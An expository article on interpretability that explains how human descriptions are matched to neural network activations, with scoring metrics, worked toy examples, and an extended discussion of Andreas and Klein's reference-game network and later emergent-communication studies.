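# Interpreting neural network representations by matching them to human descriptions

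## How words can be compared with a network's internal activity

Interpretability is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, often billions, which are set by an automatic training procedure. Engineers choose the procedure, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this choice determines how the network learns, not what it learns. The finished network may work very well, but its numbers have no labels describing what they do.

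Researchers can get labels by asking people to describe the same pictures or sentences that they feed to the network. They then look for regular correspondences between people's words and the network's internal activity. The network never receives these words; researchers use them to measure what it represents. Most of the difficulty lies in knowing what a strong correspondence shows about the network.

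### Layers, units and directions

A photograph enters an image network as a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. The network transforms the grid in stages, or layers. The first layer computes a new list of numbers from the grid, the next layer computes another list from that one, and so on up to an output such as "goldfish" or "shark", the labels in an introductory example from *ChannelExplorer* (2025). Write $x$ for the photograph and $f^{(l)}$ for the arithmetic of layer $l$. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*,

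$$\mathbf{a}^{(0)} = x, \qquad \mathbf{a}^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The list $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is the layer's activation for that photograph, though researchers also call a single entry in the list an activation. Early layers typically extract edges and changes in brightness, while later layers extract more complex patterns that help detect objects. In many image networks, a layer's output is a stack of maps, or channels, each showing where some pattern occurs in the picture.

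*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" to mean any part of a network that produces one number per input. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel whose activation map has been reduced to one number, or a weighted sum of several neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a layer has only two neurons, one that responds to fur and one that responds to indoor scenes, and that the flamingo is in an indoor enclosure.

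| Picture | Fur neuron | Indoor neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| bear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| monkey | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| flamingo | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No cut-off on the fur neuron separates the pets from the other animals, because the bear scores as high as the cat. The indoor neuron doesn't separate them either, because of the flamingo. The sum of the two activations does, with any cut-off between 1.0 and 1.5. Each picture is a point in a plane (the layer's activation space), and the sum measures how far the point lies along the diagonal vector $(1, 1)$, which is called a direction. The reading of an activation $h$ along a direction $\phi$ is $\phi^\top h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

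Researchers look at directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. A common explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how they can fit. If unit vectors may have inner products of up to some small $\varepsilon$, rather than exactly zero, the number that fit into an $n$-dimensional space grows exponentially with $n$. However, the vectors then interfere with each other. For example, if five directions in a plane form a regular pentagon and only the first is active, at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour gives $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ instead of 0. A network can tolerate such errors as long as few features are active at once. The idea that concepts correspond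 to directions is still a hypothesis, with a strong version (all concepts do) and a weak one (some do), and Barez and colleagues treat neither as proven.

### From words to a score

Studies that match words to activations go through much the same four steps.

They begin by choosing something in the network: a neuron, a direction, or a whole activation space.

Researchers then collect human descriptions. For instance, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, take the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly, called the neuron's exemplar set, and ask people what the regions have in common. Other studies ask people to describe inputs without reference to a particular neuron, or to describe how two images differ. The choice matters because someone who sees only an exemplar set cannot tell whether the images that did not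 activate the neuron share the same property.

The step after that puts words and activations into a comparable form, usually two lists of numbers over the same inputs. For a unit $k$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the activation vector $a$ has one entry per input, the unit's activation on it:

$$a_i = f_k(x_i).$$

For a description $t$, the description vector $c$ also has one entry per input, the degree to which the description applies:

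$$c_i = P(t \mid x_i).$$

With human raters, $c_i$ is the fraction of them who agree that $t$ is true of input $i$. The entries can also come from a labelled dataset or from a model used in place of the raters, and an input can be a whole picture, a single pixel or a single word in a text. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on different inputs from those used to write it, since otherwise it can fit chance features of the pictures its writer saw. People can also predict activations without a verbal description. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) show a person visual aids for a feature and measure how well that person predicts where it will activate in a new image. A single pair of lists is not enough to compare a whole activation space with human descriptions, so researchers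 put both into a richer common form, such as the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

The last step measures the match. Three of the usual scores need yes-or-no entries. Let $B(a)$ be the vector with a 1 wherever the activation falls in the top fraction of all activations (the top 5 per cent, say) and a 0 elsewhere, and let $B(c)$ have a 1 wherever $c_i$ is at least one half. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(c)\rVert_1},$$

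$$\text{IoU} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1 + \lVert B(c)\rVert_1 - B(a)\cdot B(c)}.$$

The product $B(a)\cdot B(c)$ is the number of inputs on which the unit is active and the description applies, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the number of ones in a vector. Recall is therefore the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) divides $B(a)\cdot B(c)$ by the number of inputs that activate the unit, fit the description, or both.

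Pearson correlation works on the graded values. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation,

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\sum_i \big(a_i - \mu(a)\big)\big(c_i - \mu(c)\big)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(c)}.$$

It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, and near 0 when they have little or no linear relationship.

### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues consider a unit that is active on three of their six pictures (the dog, the cat and the other dog) and silent on the rest, so $B(a) = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. Each of four candidate descriptions also gives a vector: "dog" gives $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$, "cat" gives $(0,1,0,0,0,0)$, "pet" gives $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, and "animal" gives a 1 everywhere. They tabulate recall, precision and IoU. The correlations can be calculated by applying the formula to the same yes-or-no vectors.

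| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, and the formula leaves out pictures that don't activate it. Precision has the opposite weakness and gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU and correlation are both highest for "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal", however, because its vector is constant, so its standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Oikarinen and colleagues use this toy example to motivate proper tests of which scores are reliable.

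The cut-off also affects the ranking. If we instead use the graded sums from the two-neuron layer, $(1.7, 1.8, 1.5, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9)$, "pet" still comes first, with a correlation of 0.97. But "cat" now scores 0.59 and "dog" 0.56, the reverse of their order in the table, because the cat produced the highest activation.

Changing the score cannot make up for a poor choice of pictures. The sum in the two-neuron layer actually measures fur plus indoors. The description "furry animal indoors" has the same vector as "pet" over these six pictures, so it gets the same result on every score. A picture of a bear in a living room would separate the two descriptions, because the sum would be about 1.8 even though the bear is not a pet. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the two descriptions belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available observations cannot tell apart. Only inputs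 that fit one description but not the other can split the class.

"Precision" in one paper can mean "recall" in another, depending on whether the paper treats the unit's activation or the description as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. (Predicting a unit's activations from its description alone is called simulation.) A picture that activates the unit but doesn't fit the description is then a miss, and a picture that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit is a false alarm. If we instead treat the unit as a detector and measure how well it finds pets, misses and false alarms swap, and so do recall and precision. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues use this second convention in a 2015 paper on scene-recognition networks. IoU and correlation are the same under both conventions.

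### Probe, training signal or describer

In all of this work, the network is fully trained before anyone collects any words. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) calls this using language as a probe rather than as supervision, and applies it to a network that had learned a reference game with no access to language. "Probe" more commonly means a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method. Because the classifier is itself trained, it may succeed by memorising its examples rather than by extracting information from the network.

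Language can also be a training signal for the subject network. Barez and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which force the computation through a layer whose entries stand for concepts people chose in advance. If an entry in that layer matches the word "striped", the match confirms that the training worked, but it is not evidence that the network would have learned to represent stripes without that training.

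A more recent method leaves the subject network unchanged and trains a second model, called a verbalizer, to turn its activations into text. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers record an activation, pair it with a question and an answer about what it encodes, and fine-tune a language model on many such triplets. The verbalizer has extensive knowledge of its own, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct the original input from the activation and infer a plausible explanation from that input. Its explanation could then be true of the input but tell us little about how the subject network processed it.

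### What a match can show

People who say that a network "represents" pets may mean different things, and each meaning requires different evidence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) classifies the uses of the word across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. It distinguishes between a state that carries information, a state that holds it in a usable format, and a state that the system actually uses. For matches between words and activations, it helps to distinguish four claims.

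The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the activation depends statistically on whether the picture shows a pet. Even the raw pixels meet this condition. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina's output, which contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before a simple method could extract it.

A selective response is a stronger finding. A single unit's activation is high when the description applies and low when it does not, and researchers can see this without building an elaborate decoder. The scores for the pets unit measure this selectivity, at least when they count inputs that leave the unit inactive as well as those that activate it. According to Joshi and colleagues, a description that predicts when a feature activates separates activating from non-activating contexts but does not confirm that the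 feature plays any causal role.

The space as a whole has regular structure if relations between meanings correspond to relations between vectors. For example, a single fixed transformation might take the vector for any description to the vector for its negation. This could be true even in a network where no individual neuron matches any word.

The remaining claim is that the network uses what the researchers have found. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a criterion of this kind from the philosopher Harding: a system must use the information that a pattern of activation carries in order to perform its task. Matching alone cannot establish this, because a layer may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Researchers have to intervene. A standard way is to remove a direction $w$ from the activation,

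$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w,$$

and to watch the output. In the two-neuron layer, removing $(1,1)$ turns the first dog's activation from $(0.9, 0.8)$ into $(0.05, -0.05)$, and the reading along the pet direction drops from 1.7 to zero. If the network now fails at tasks that involve pets, the direction mattered, provided the removal did not damage something else as well. If nothing changes, the result is less clear than one would like. Barez and colleagues note that a redundant copy of the information, or another route through the network, may have preserved the behaviour.

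Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a feature should require that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it is causally relevant to the concept in question, while Joshi and colleagues apply the word to any subspace of the representation, whose meaning must then be shown. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a unit, from output-based explanations, which describe how the network's output changes when the unit's activation changes. They deal only with input-based explanations, but suspect that an ideal account of a unit would include both kinds, possibly with a different description for each.

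## A network that plays a reference game, compared with human speakers

Andreas and Klein used human language to probe a small network whose first half sends its second half a message indicating which objects in a scene to pick. They compared these messages with people's descriptions of the same scenes, then altered the messages and checked whether the output changed as logic predicts. The paper is only a few pages long, but it includes both a match and an intervention, and the network is simple enough to work out by hand how each might mislead.

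### The game and its human players

In a reference game, a speaker has to get a listener to pick the right objects. In this version, each scene contains 1 to 20 objects, and the target is some subset of them. Both players see all the objects, but only the speaker knows which ones are in the target.

The human data come from *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation* (FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2013), which studied how people refer to groups of objects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw photographs with some objects circled. They imagined instructing a robot and completed a sentence that began "Please pick up". Each scene received twenty answers, which varied a good deal. For one scene with 11 objects, six answers listed the colours of the circled objects (green, red, orange and yellow). Others excluded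 anything brown or blue, and one excluded "the blue piece and brown wedge".

Most of these answers also have a logical form, a formula that is true of exactly the objects the answer picks out. For example, "All items that are not brown or blue" becomes $\neg(\text{brown}(x) \lor \text{blue}(x))$, where $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or" ($\land$ will mean "and"). Andreas and Klein count 4,170 expressions for 273 instances of the game in the dataset, slightly more than the 3,938 labelled expressions and 269 scenes that FitzGerald and colleagues report.

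FitzGerald and colleagues produced most of the formulas with a parser, a program that turns sentences into formulas. On a hand-labelled sample, the parser reached about 95 per cent precision and 70 per cent recall. For their training set, they kept only scenes in which it handled at least 15 of the 20 sentences, so the human descriptions in the comparison are skewed towards those that translate easily into logic.

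Andreas and Klein trained a network on the same game without any words. The encoder, which plays the speaker, is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes its input step by step and updates a list of numbers as it goes. It receives the scene and the target labels and ends with a list of 64 numbers, the message $f$. The decoder plays the listener. For each object in the scene, it takes $f$ and that object's features and outputs yes or no. Andreas and Klein randomly generated the training scenes and targets in the same form as those in the human data. After training, the network labelled nearly every object correctly.

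High accuracy doesn't show what the 64 numbers mean. They might represent a list of the target objects, a rule such as "not blue", or something no person would ever say.

### Matching messages without a dictionary

Shortly before, Andreas, Dragan and Klein had worked on a more general form of this problem in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They wanted to translate neuralese, their name for the vectors that networks send each other to cooperate, into English. Translation programs usually learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but no such pairs exist here because nobody speaks both languages.

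An obvious substitute is to find the situations in which a network sends a given vector and take the phrase that people use most often in those situations. But this favours phrases that are common, whether or not they are informative. Andreas and colleagues instead compared what a listener could conclude from each message. Suppose the speaker sees $x_a$, the listener sees $x_b$, and the listener receives the message $z$. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief about what the speaker sees should be

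$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}.$$

A phrase is a good translation of a vector if it leads to nearly the same belief. The method measures the difference between two beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. It averages this divergence over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur and selects the human phrase with the lowest average.

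Andreas and colleagues matched messages by the beliefs they give a listener, rather than by the listener's actions, because they wanted people to form true beliefs about the network. Their paper includes an example where the two methods give different translations. One language has a name for every shape, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the target. "Many" is the nearest word in meaning to "hexagon", but in the game they describe, "few" is the only word that guarantees the correct pull, although it gives the listener a false belief about the shape. They also proved that matching beliefs loses little reward in play. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the average divergence is at most $D$, a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward.

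The method outperformed the alternatives in games with pairs of colours and pairs of bird photographs. It had more difficulty with a driving game in which two cars that could not see each other had to cross paths without colliding. The human messages for this game came from about 400 games between paid players. A simulated human listener had to guess which of two situations a translated network message came from. The listener was right 57 per cent of the time with belief matching, 50 per cent with random translations, and 45 per cent with the phrase people used most often. It was right 77 per cent of the time with untranslated human messages. The simulated listener agreed with real people on only 77 per cent of driving examples.

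### Holding the message fixed and changing the scene

Andreas and Klein kept the principle that two messages mean the same thing if they have the same effect on a listener, but represented that effect with yes-or-no answers about objects rather than with beliefs.

Comparing these answers only in the scene the message was about is not enough, because every successful message picks out the same targets there. Suppose a scene contains a red square, a green circle and a green triangle, and the last two are the targets. A person says "everything but the squares". The network produces a vector, and the decoder accepts the circle and the triangle. The two messages agree, but "the green ones" and "everything that isn't red" would also pick out those two objects.

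The solution is to keep each message and change the scene. We can run the decoder on the old vector $f$ and objects from a new scene, and evaluate the person's formula on the same objects. The answers over many scenes form the message's denotation table. Here is a made-up table for three scenes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order the objects appear.

| Message from scene 1 | Scene 1: red square, green circle, green triangle | Scene 2: green square, red circle, blue triangle | Scene 3: green circle, blue square, red triangle | Agreement with the network |
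|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's vector | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 | |
| "everything but the squares" | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 8 of 9 |
| "everything that isn't red" | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 | 6 of 9 |
| exact copies of the targets | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 5 of 9 |
| "the green ones" | 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 4 of 9 |

All the candidates match the decoder perfectly in scene 1, but their results differ in the other two scenes. "Everything but the squares" comes closest, matching the decoder on 8 of 9 objects and two of three whole scenes. Its one mismatch is the blue square in scene 3, which the decoder accepts.

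The table does not depend on how a rule is worded. In the slides for their talk, Andreas and Klein compare "not the red squares" with "not red or not square", which are logically equivalent and so give the same answers in every possible scene. Having the same table is only an approximate test of equivalence, since two different rules can share a table if the sampled scenes contain no object on which they differ.

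Andreas and Klein built a table for the network's message in each test scene and compared it with the predictions of three theories. The random theory accepts or rejects each object by chance. The literal theory accepts an object only if it exactly matches one of the original targets, as a listener would if given only a list of those targets. The human theory applies the formula that people used most often for the original scene.

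| Theory | Objects | Whole scenes | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Literal | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The object column overstates how well the literal theory matches the decoder. The theory rejects most objects in a new scene, yet it still agrees with the decoder on 74 per cent of them, presumably because the decoder rejects most of them too. Full tables are a much better test, and on these the human theory agrees with the decoder seven times as often as the literal one. The network has evidently learned something more general than a list of targets.

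Still, about two thirds of the messages differ somewhere from the human formula. Some of these differences may arise because the theory uses a single formula per scene to represent people's answers. In the 11-object scene, the most common formula covered only six of twenty answers. A network message equivalent to "not brown or blue" would count as a failure there, although three people gave that rule.

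### Fitting a matrix for "not", "and" and "or"

The tables show that many messages have human-like meanings, but they don't show how the vectors for related meanings relate to each other. The network might assign each rule an arbitrary point in the 64-dimensional space. In that case, knowing the vector for "red" would not help us find the vector for "not red".

To find out, Andreas and Klein looked for pairs of network messages whose tables matched two human formulas, one the negation of the other. If $f$ has the same table as "red" and $f'$ the same table as "not red", the words certify that $f'$ negates $f$. They then asked whether a single matrix $N$ takes every such $f$ to its partner, and estimated it by least squares:

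$$\hat N = \arg\min_N \sum_i \lVert N f_i - f'_i \rVert^2 .$$

The solution follows in two steps. Put the vectors $f_i$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $F$, and their partners as the columns of $F'$. The total error is then $\lVert NF - F' \rVert^2$, and its derivative with respect to $N$ is $2(NF - F')F^\top$. Setting this to zero gives

$$\hat N = F' F^\top (F F^\top)^{-1},$$

as long as the messages span all 64 dimensions. To see what the formula does, imagine that messages are single numbers. If three rules have the messages 2, −1 and 3, and their negations have −2.1, 0.9 and −2.8, then $\hat N = (-4.2 - 0.9 - 8.4)/(4 + 1 + 9) \approx -0.96$. Negation in this toy network nearly amounts to changing the sign.

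"And" and "or" combine two rules, so Andreas and Klein collected triples in which $f''$ has the meaning of the combination. Since "red and square" means the same as "square and red", they applied the same matrix $M$ to both inputs:

$$\hat M = \arg\min_M \sum_i \lVert M f_i + M f'_i - f''_i \rVert^2 .$$

Because $Mf_i + Mf'_i = M(f_i + f'_i)$, this is the same problem as before, with $g_i = f_i + f'_i$ as the columns of a matrix $G$. The solution is $\hat M = F'' G^\top (G G^\top)^{-1}$. Fitting the triples for "and" and "or" separately gives a matrix for each.

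For the test, they took messages with known formulas from scenes outside the training set, applied the matrix to each, and gave the resulting vector to the decoder. They then compared the decoder's answers with the logically correct ones.

| Operation | Theory | Objects | Whole scenes | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | Literal | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| | Logical | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
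| "and" | Literal | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| | Logical | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| "or" | Literal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Logical | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Negation works best. When Andreas and Klein plotted the messages in two dimensions, the transformed vectors landed close to the true negations, which were roughly mirror images of the original messages through a central point. The object score for "and" is almost as high, but the literal theory scores only 9 points lower. A rule with "and" accepts few objects, so a theory that usually predicts "no" will usually be right. The gap is clearer for the full tables, at 0.37 against 0.01. For "or" the full-table score is only 0.19, and Andreas and Klein conclude that neither "and" nor "or" is linear everywhere in the space.

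These results are stronger than a match between words and vectors. The matrix produces a vector that the encoder did not send, and we can predict from logic how the decoder will respond to it. So the decoder uses the regularity. But the encoder may not negate anything by multiplying by $N$, since it could produce the vector for "not red" directly from the scene.

### Why addition cannot fully capture "and" or "or"

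The lower scores for "and" and "or" have a mathematical explanation that the paper does not give. Suppose that every meaning had exactly one vector. "Red and red" means "red", so an exact matrix for "and" has to satisfy

$$Mf + Mf = f, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad Mf = \tfrac{1}{2} f$$

for every message $f$. If the messages span the space, $M$ is half the identity matrix, and combining two rules with "and" always gives the midpoint of their vectors. But "red or red" also means "red", so the matrix for "or" has to be half the identity as well. "Red and square" would then have the same vector as "red or square", and the decoder would have to give the same answers for both. Exact linear maps for the two operations cannot exist together.

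Neither "and" nor "or" can be represented by a midpoint, even without the other. "Red, and a red square" means "a red square", so the midpoint between the vectors for "red" and "red square" would have to be the vector for "red square". This is possible only if the two vectors are identical. The same problem arises for "or", because "red, or a red square" means "red". Negation doesn't have this problem, since reversing the sign of every vector is a consistent way to negate.

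The fitted matrices can nevertheless do well because the network does not have one vector per meaning. The decoder gives yes-or-no answers, so a whole region of vectors produces the same answers, and a map only has to reach the right region. As an illustration, let a message have one entry for each kind of object, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, plus an extra entry that is always 1. A matrix can use the extra entry to add a constant. For a kind of object with entries $s$ and $s'$ in the two messages, it can compute $s + s' - 1$ for "and" and $s + s' + 1$ for "or":

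| $s$ | $s'$ | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Every sign is right, so a decoder that only checks signs would make no mistakes. But the sizes have changed, and this affects the next operation. If an object fits neither of two rules but fits a third, "the first and the second, or the third" should accept it. The "and" step gives −3, the "or" step then gives $-3 + 1 + 1 = -1$, and the decoder rejects the object. Andreas and Klein leave open what happens with nested operations. In this toy case, nested operations fail unless something resets the entries to $\pm 1$ between steps.

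Whether a simple map can perform a logical operation depends on how a system represents meanings. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) shows that no linear map can negate under one encoding of true and false, but that one can under another. Under the second encoding, maps that multiply entries of their inputs can represent the other logical connectives. The sum $Mf + Mf'$ has no such products. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each concept as a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, instead of a single vector. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is their linear sum, and "not" is everything at right angles to a subspace. A subspace intersected with itself is unchanged, so "red and red" means the same as "red". However, the designers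 built this representation to have logical structure, so it tells us little about what an ordinary network would learn.

### How much of the logic comes from the task

Andreas and Klein conclude that representations can develop a kind of syntax "spontaneously". The network did learn without words, but its training setup could still reflect how people group things. Its training targets had the same form as those in the human game, and they note that all three logical operations occur in the training data, in groups like "all green objects that are not a triangle". A network that has to transmit such groups will do well with a code for colours, shapes and exclusions. The network also receives each object as a list of attributes that people chose. And since the decoder handles one object at a time, each message has to work as a rule about single objects.

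The decoder may make negation easy to find. If its score for an object were a weighted sum of the entries of $f$, with positive scores meaning yes, then changing the sign of $f$ would reverse every answer, whatever the network had learned. The real decoder is a multilayer network, so this isn't guaranteed, but the simpler case still makes a negation that looks like a mirror image less surprising.

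An obvious control would be to train the same network on arbitrary target sets with no short description and repeat the analysis. The paper compares theories of one network's behaviour and does not include this control.

Later experiments support the suspicion that the task matters a great deal. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) trained pairs of networks, a teacher and a student, on three games with coloured shapes. In the ordinary reference game, the teacher had to convey a single target image. In the set game, it had to convey a group of different images that shared a concept, such as "red triangle" or "blue or rectangle". In the concept game, the student saw different examples of the concept from those the teacher saw. Mu and Goodman used adjusted mutual information to measure how closely messages corresponded to concepts. It is near 0 when the match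 is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The reference game produced a score of 0.04, the set game 0.59 and the concept game 0.66, even though students in the reference game were the most accurate. The games contain different concepts, which might account for some of the gap, but teachers trained on sets or concepts still scored 0.43 and 0.60 when Mu and Goodman tested all the teachers on the same reference games. Training on sets or concepts therefore led networks of the same design to develop a much more regular code than training on the reference game did.

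*Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) discusses games with fewer symbols than situations, in which players can succeed every time only if they use a special negation symbol. In the basic version, the players agree from the start on which symbol this is and what it does. Any negation found in such a code is therefore mostly a result of the game's rules.

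Another weakness in the 2017 results is that Andreas and Klein tested their matrices only on messages whose tables already matched a known formula. The 97 per cent for negation therefore covers only messages for which the network already behaves like a person using logic, and the result might be quite different for other messages. Those messages could be tested without any human words, because if $N$ performs negation, the decoder's answers to $Nf$ should be the reverse of its answers to $f$ for any message $f$.

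Mu and Goodman ran a more demanding test, using concepts held out of training. Their messages are short strings of symbols, so instead of a matrix they trained a small language model to take the messages for two concepts and produce the message for those concepts joined by "and" or "or". They left a fifth of the combined concepts out of this model's training. In the concept game, students who received its messages for the unseen concepts were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the teacher's own messages, 56 per cent for the teacher's message for the most similar concept, and 50 per cent for random messages. The code is partly compositional, meaning that the message for a combination depends predictably on the messages for its parts. But it doesn't always combine them as English would. In one example, the message for "green and triangle" used symbols from the message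 for "green" but none from the message for "triangle".

### Later codes, and how little they can resemble words

Networks are less certain to develop human concepts when their inputs are pictures instead of lists of attributes. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined two networks that had learned to refer to photographs. Their internal representations aligned almost perfectly with each other, but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the photographs. Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, used pictures of letters in various arrangements, which a person would probably describe by naming the letters and their positions. The networks chose the right picture about 90 per cent of the time, but classifiers trained on their messages could not recover which letters the pictures contained.

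Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, returned to the idea of translating such messages into English. They trained a translation model on network messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no information about which messages and captions belonged to the same photograph. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human captions. The translations scored 9.2 when the wrong pictures that the receiving network had to rule out came from many different categories, and 6.1 when they came from the same broad group as the target (a cow, say, when the target was a giraffe). Messages from untrained networks scored only 0.07, so training had put some information about the pictures into the messages.

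A fluent translation can still contain details that are not in the message. Levy and colleagues show one that adds "and a mouse" to a scene with no visible mouse, and suspect that the model was padding the text to the usual length of a caption. They also report the CLIP score, which uses a separate model to rate how well a text fits a picture. Human captions scored 0.29, translations of trained networks' messages 0.19, and translations of untrained networks' messages 0.15. Since an untrained network's message carries almost no information, plausible English alone can account for much of the 0.19.

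The code can also change from one training run to the next. Levy and colleagues found almost no correlation between the translation scores of codes from different runs of the same game, even on identical pictures. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) measured how often a compositional code appears, counting a code as compositional if each position in a message carries its own attribute. Two agents produced such a code in 54 per cent of runs, and four agents, each seeing a part of the input, did so in all 80 runs. A single sending agent with as many possible messages as the four together produced one in 7 of 20 runs. Andreas and Klein give a single figure for each result and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how typical their network was.

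In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), one network sees a few examples of a rule that transforms a grid, such as by rotating or recolouring it, and sends eight symbols to a second network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid. The code they learn combines rules in an unfamiliar way. The paper also shows that rules held out for testing may not be new. Capone kept 212 two-step rules out of training, but an audit showed that only 6 of them were really new. The rest produced the same transformation as something in the training data, after allowing for the rotations, reflections and colour changes that training also used. Of 300 three-step rules, 100 were new. Andreas and Klein's negation result raises a similar question, because they separate training and test scenes but do not state how many of the test formulas were absent when they fitted $N$.

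On the 100 new rules, Capone's second network reproduced the whole output grid in 19 per cent of cases when training passed its error signal back through the symbols, and in 16 per cent when the first network learned from reward alone. The second network relied on the symbols under both training methods. When Capone swapped in a message written for another example, accuracy on individual cells of held-out two-step rules fell from 0.87 to 0.35 with the error signal and from 0.81 to 0.36 with reward alone. Yet the message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of its steps only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. A researcher who searched for the usual messages for each step would miss nearly all the parts of a rule, although the second network can carry out some combinations that it never met in training.

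## Networks trained on descriptions, and what a match then shows

Andreas and Klein kept language out of their network's training, so the human-like rules in its messages could not have come from language. But many image networks learn from people's descriptions, which is called language supervision. If such a network later matches descriptions, the match is weaker evidence about what networks learn by themselves, and how much weaker depends on what the training rewards.

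### A caption that only training uses

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, used captions to train networks that recognise a new category from very few pictures. The network $f_\theta$ turns each picture into a vector, and the average vector of the $K$ examples of class $n$ is the class's prototype:

$$\bar z_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_\theta(x_{n,k}).$$

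The more similar a new picture's vector is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network gives to that class. The classification loss $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct classes, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

During training, a second network (the decoder, $g_\phi$) has to predict each class's descriptions $w_{n,1}, w_{n,2}, \dots$ from a prototype $\tilde z_n$, which also averages in the pictures to be classified. The caption loss and the combined loss are

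$$\mathcal L_{\text{caption}} = -\sum_n \sum_j \log g_\phi(w_{n,j} \mid \tilde z_n), \qquad \mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal L_{\text{caption}}.$$

If the captions mention a red belly but the prototype contains nothing about colour, the decoder will predict the captions badly, and the error signal will adjust $f_\theta$ as well as the decoder. After training, Mu and colleagues discard the decoder and keep $f_\theta$. The classifier then has no text input or output, so nobody could tell from its design that it was trained with captions.

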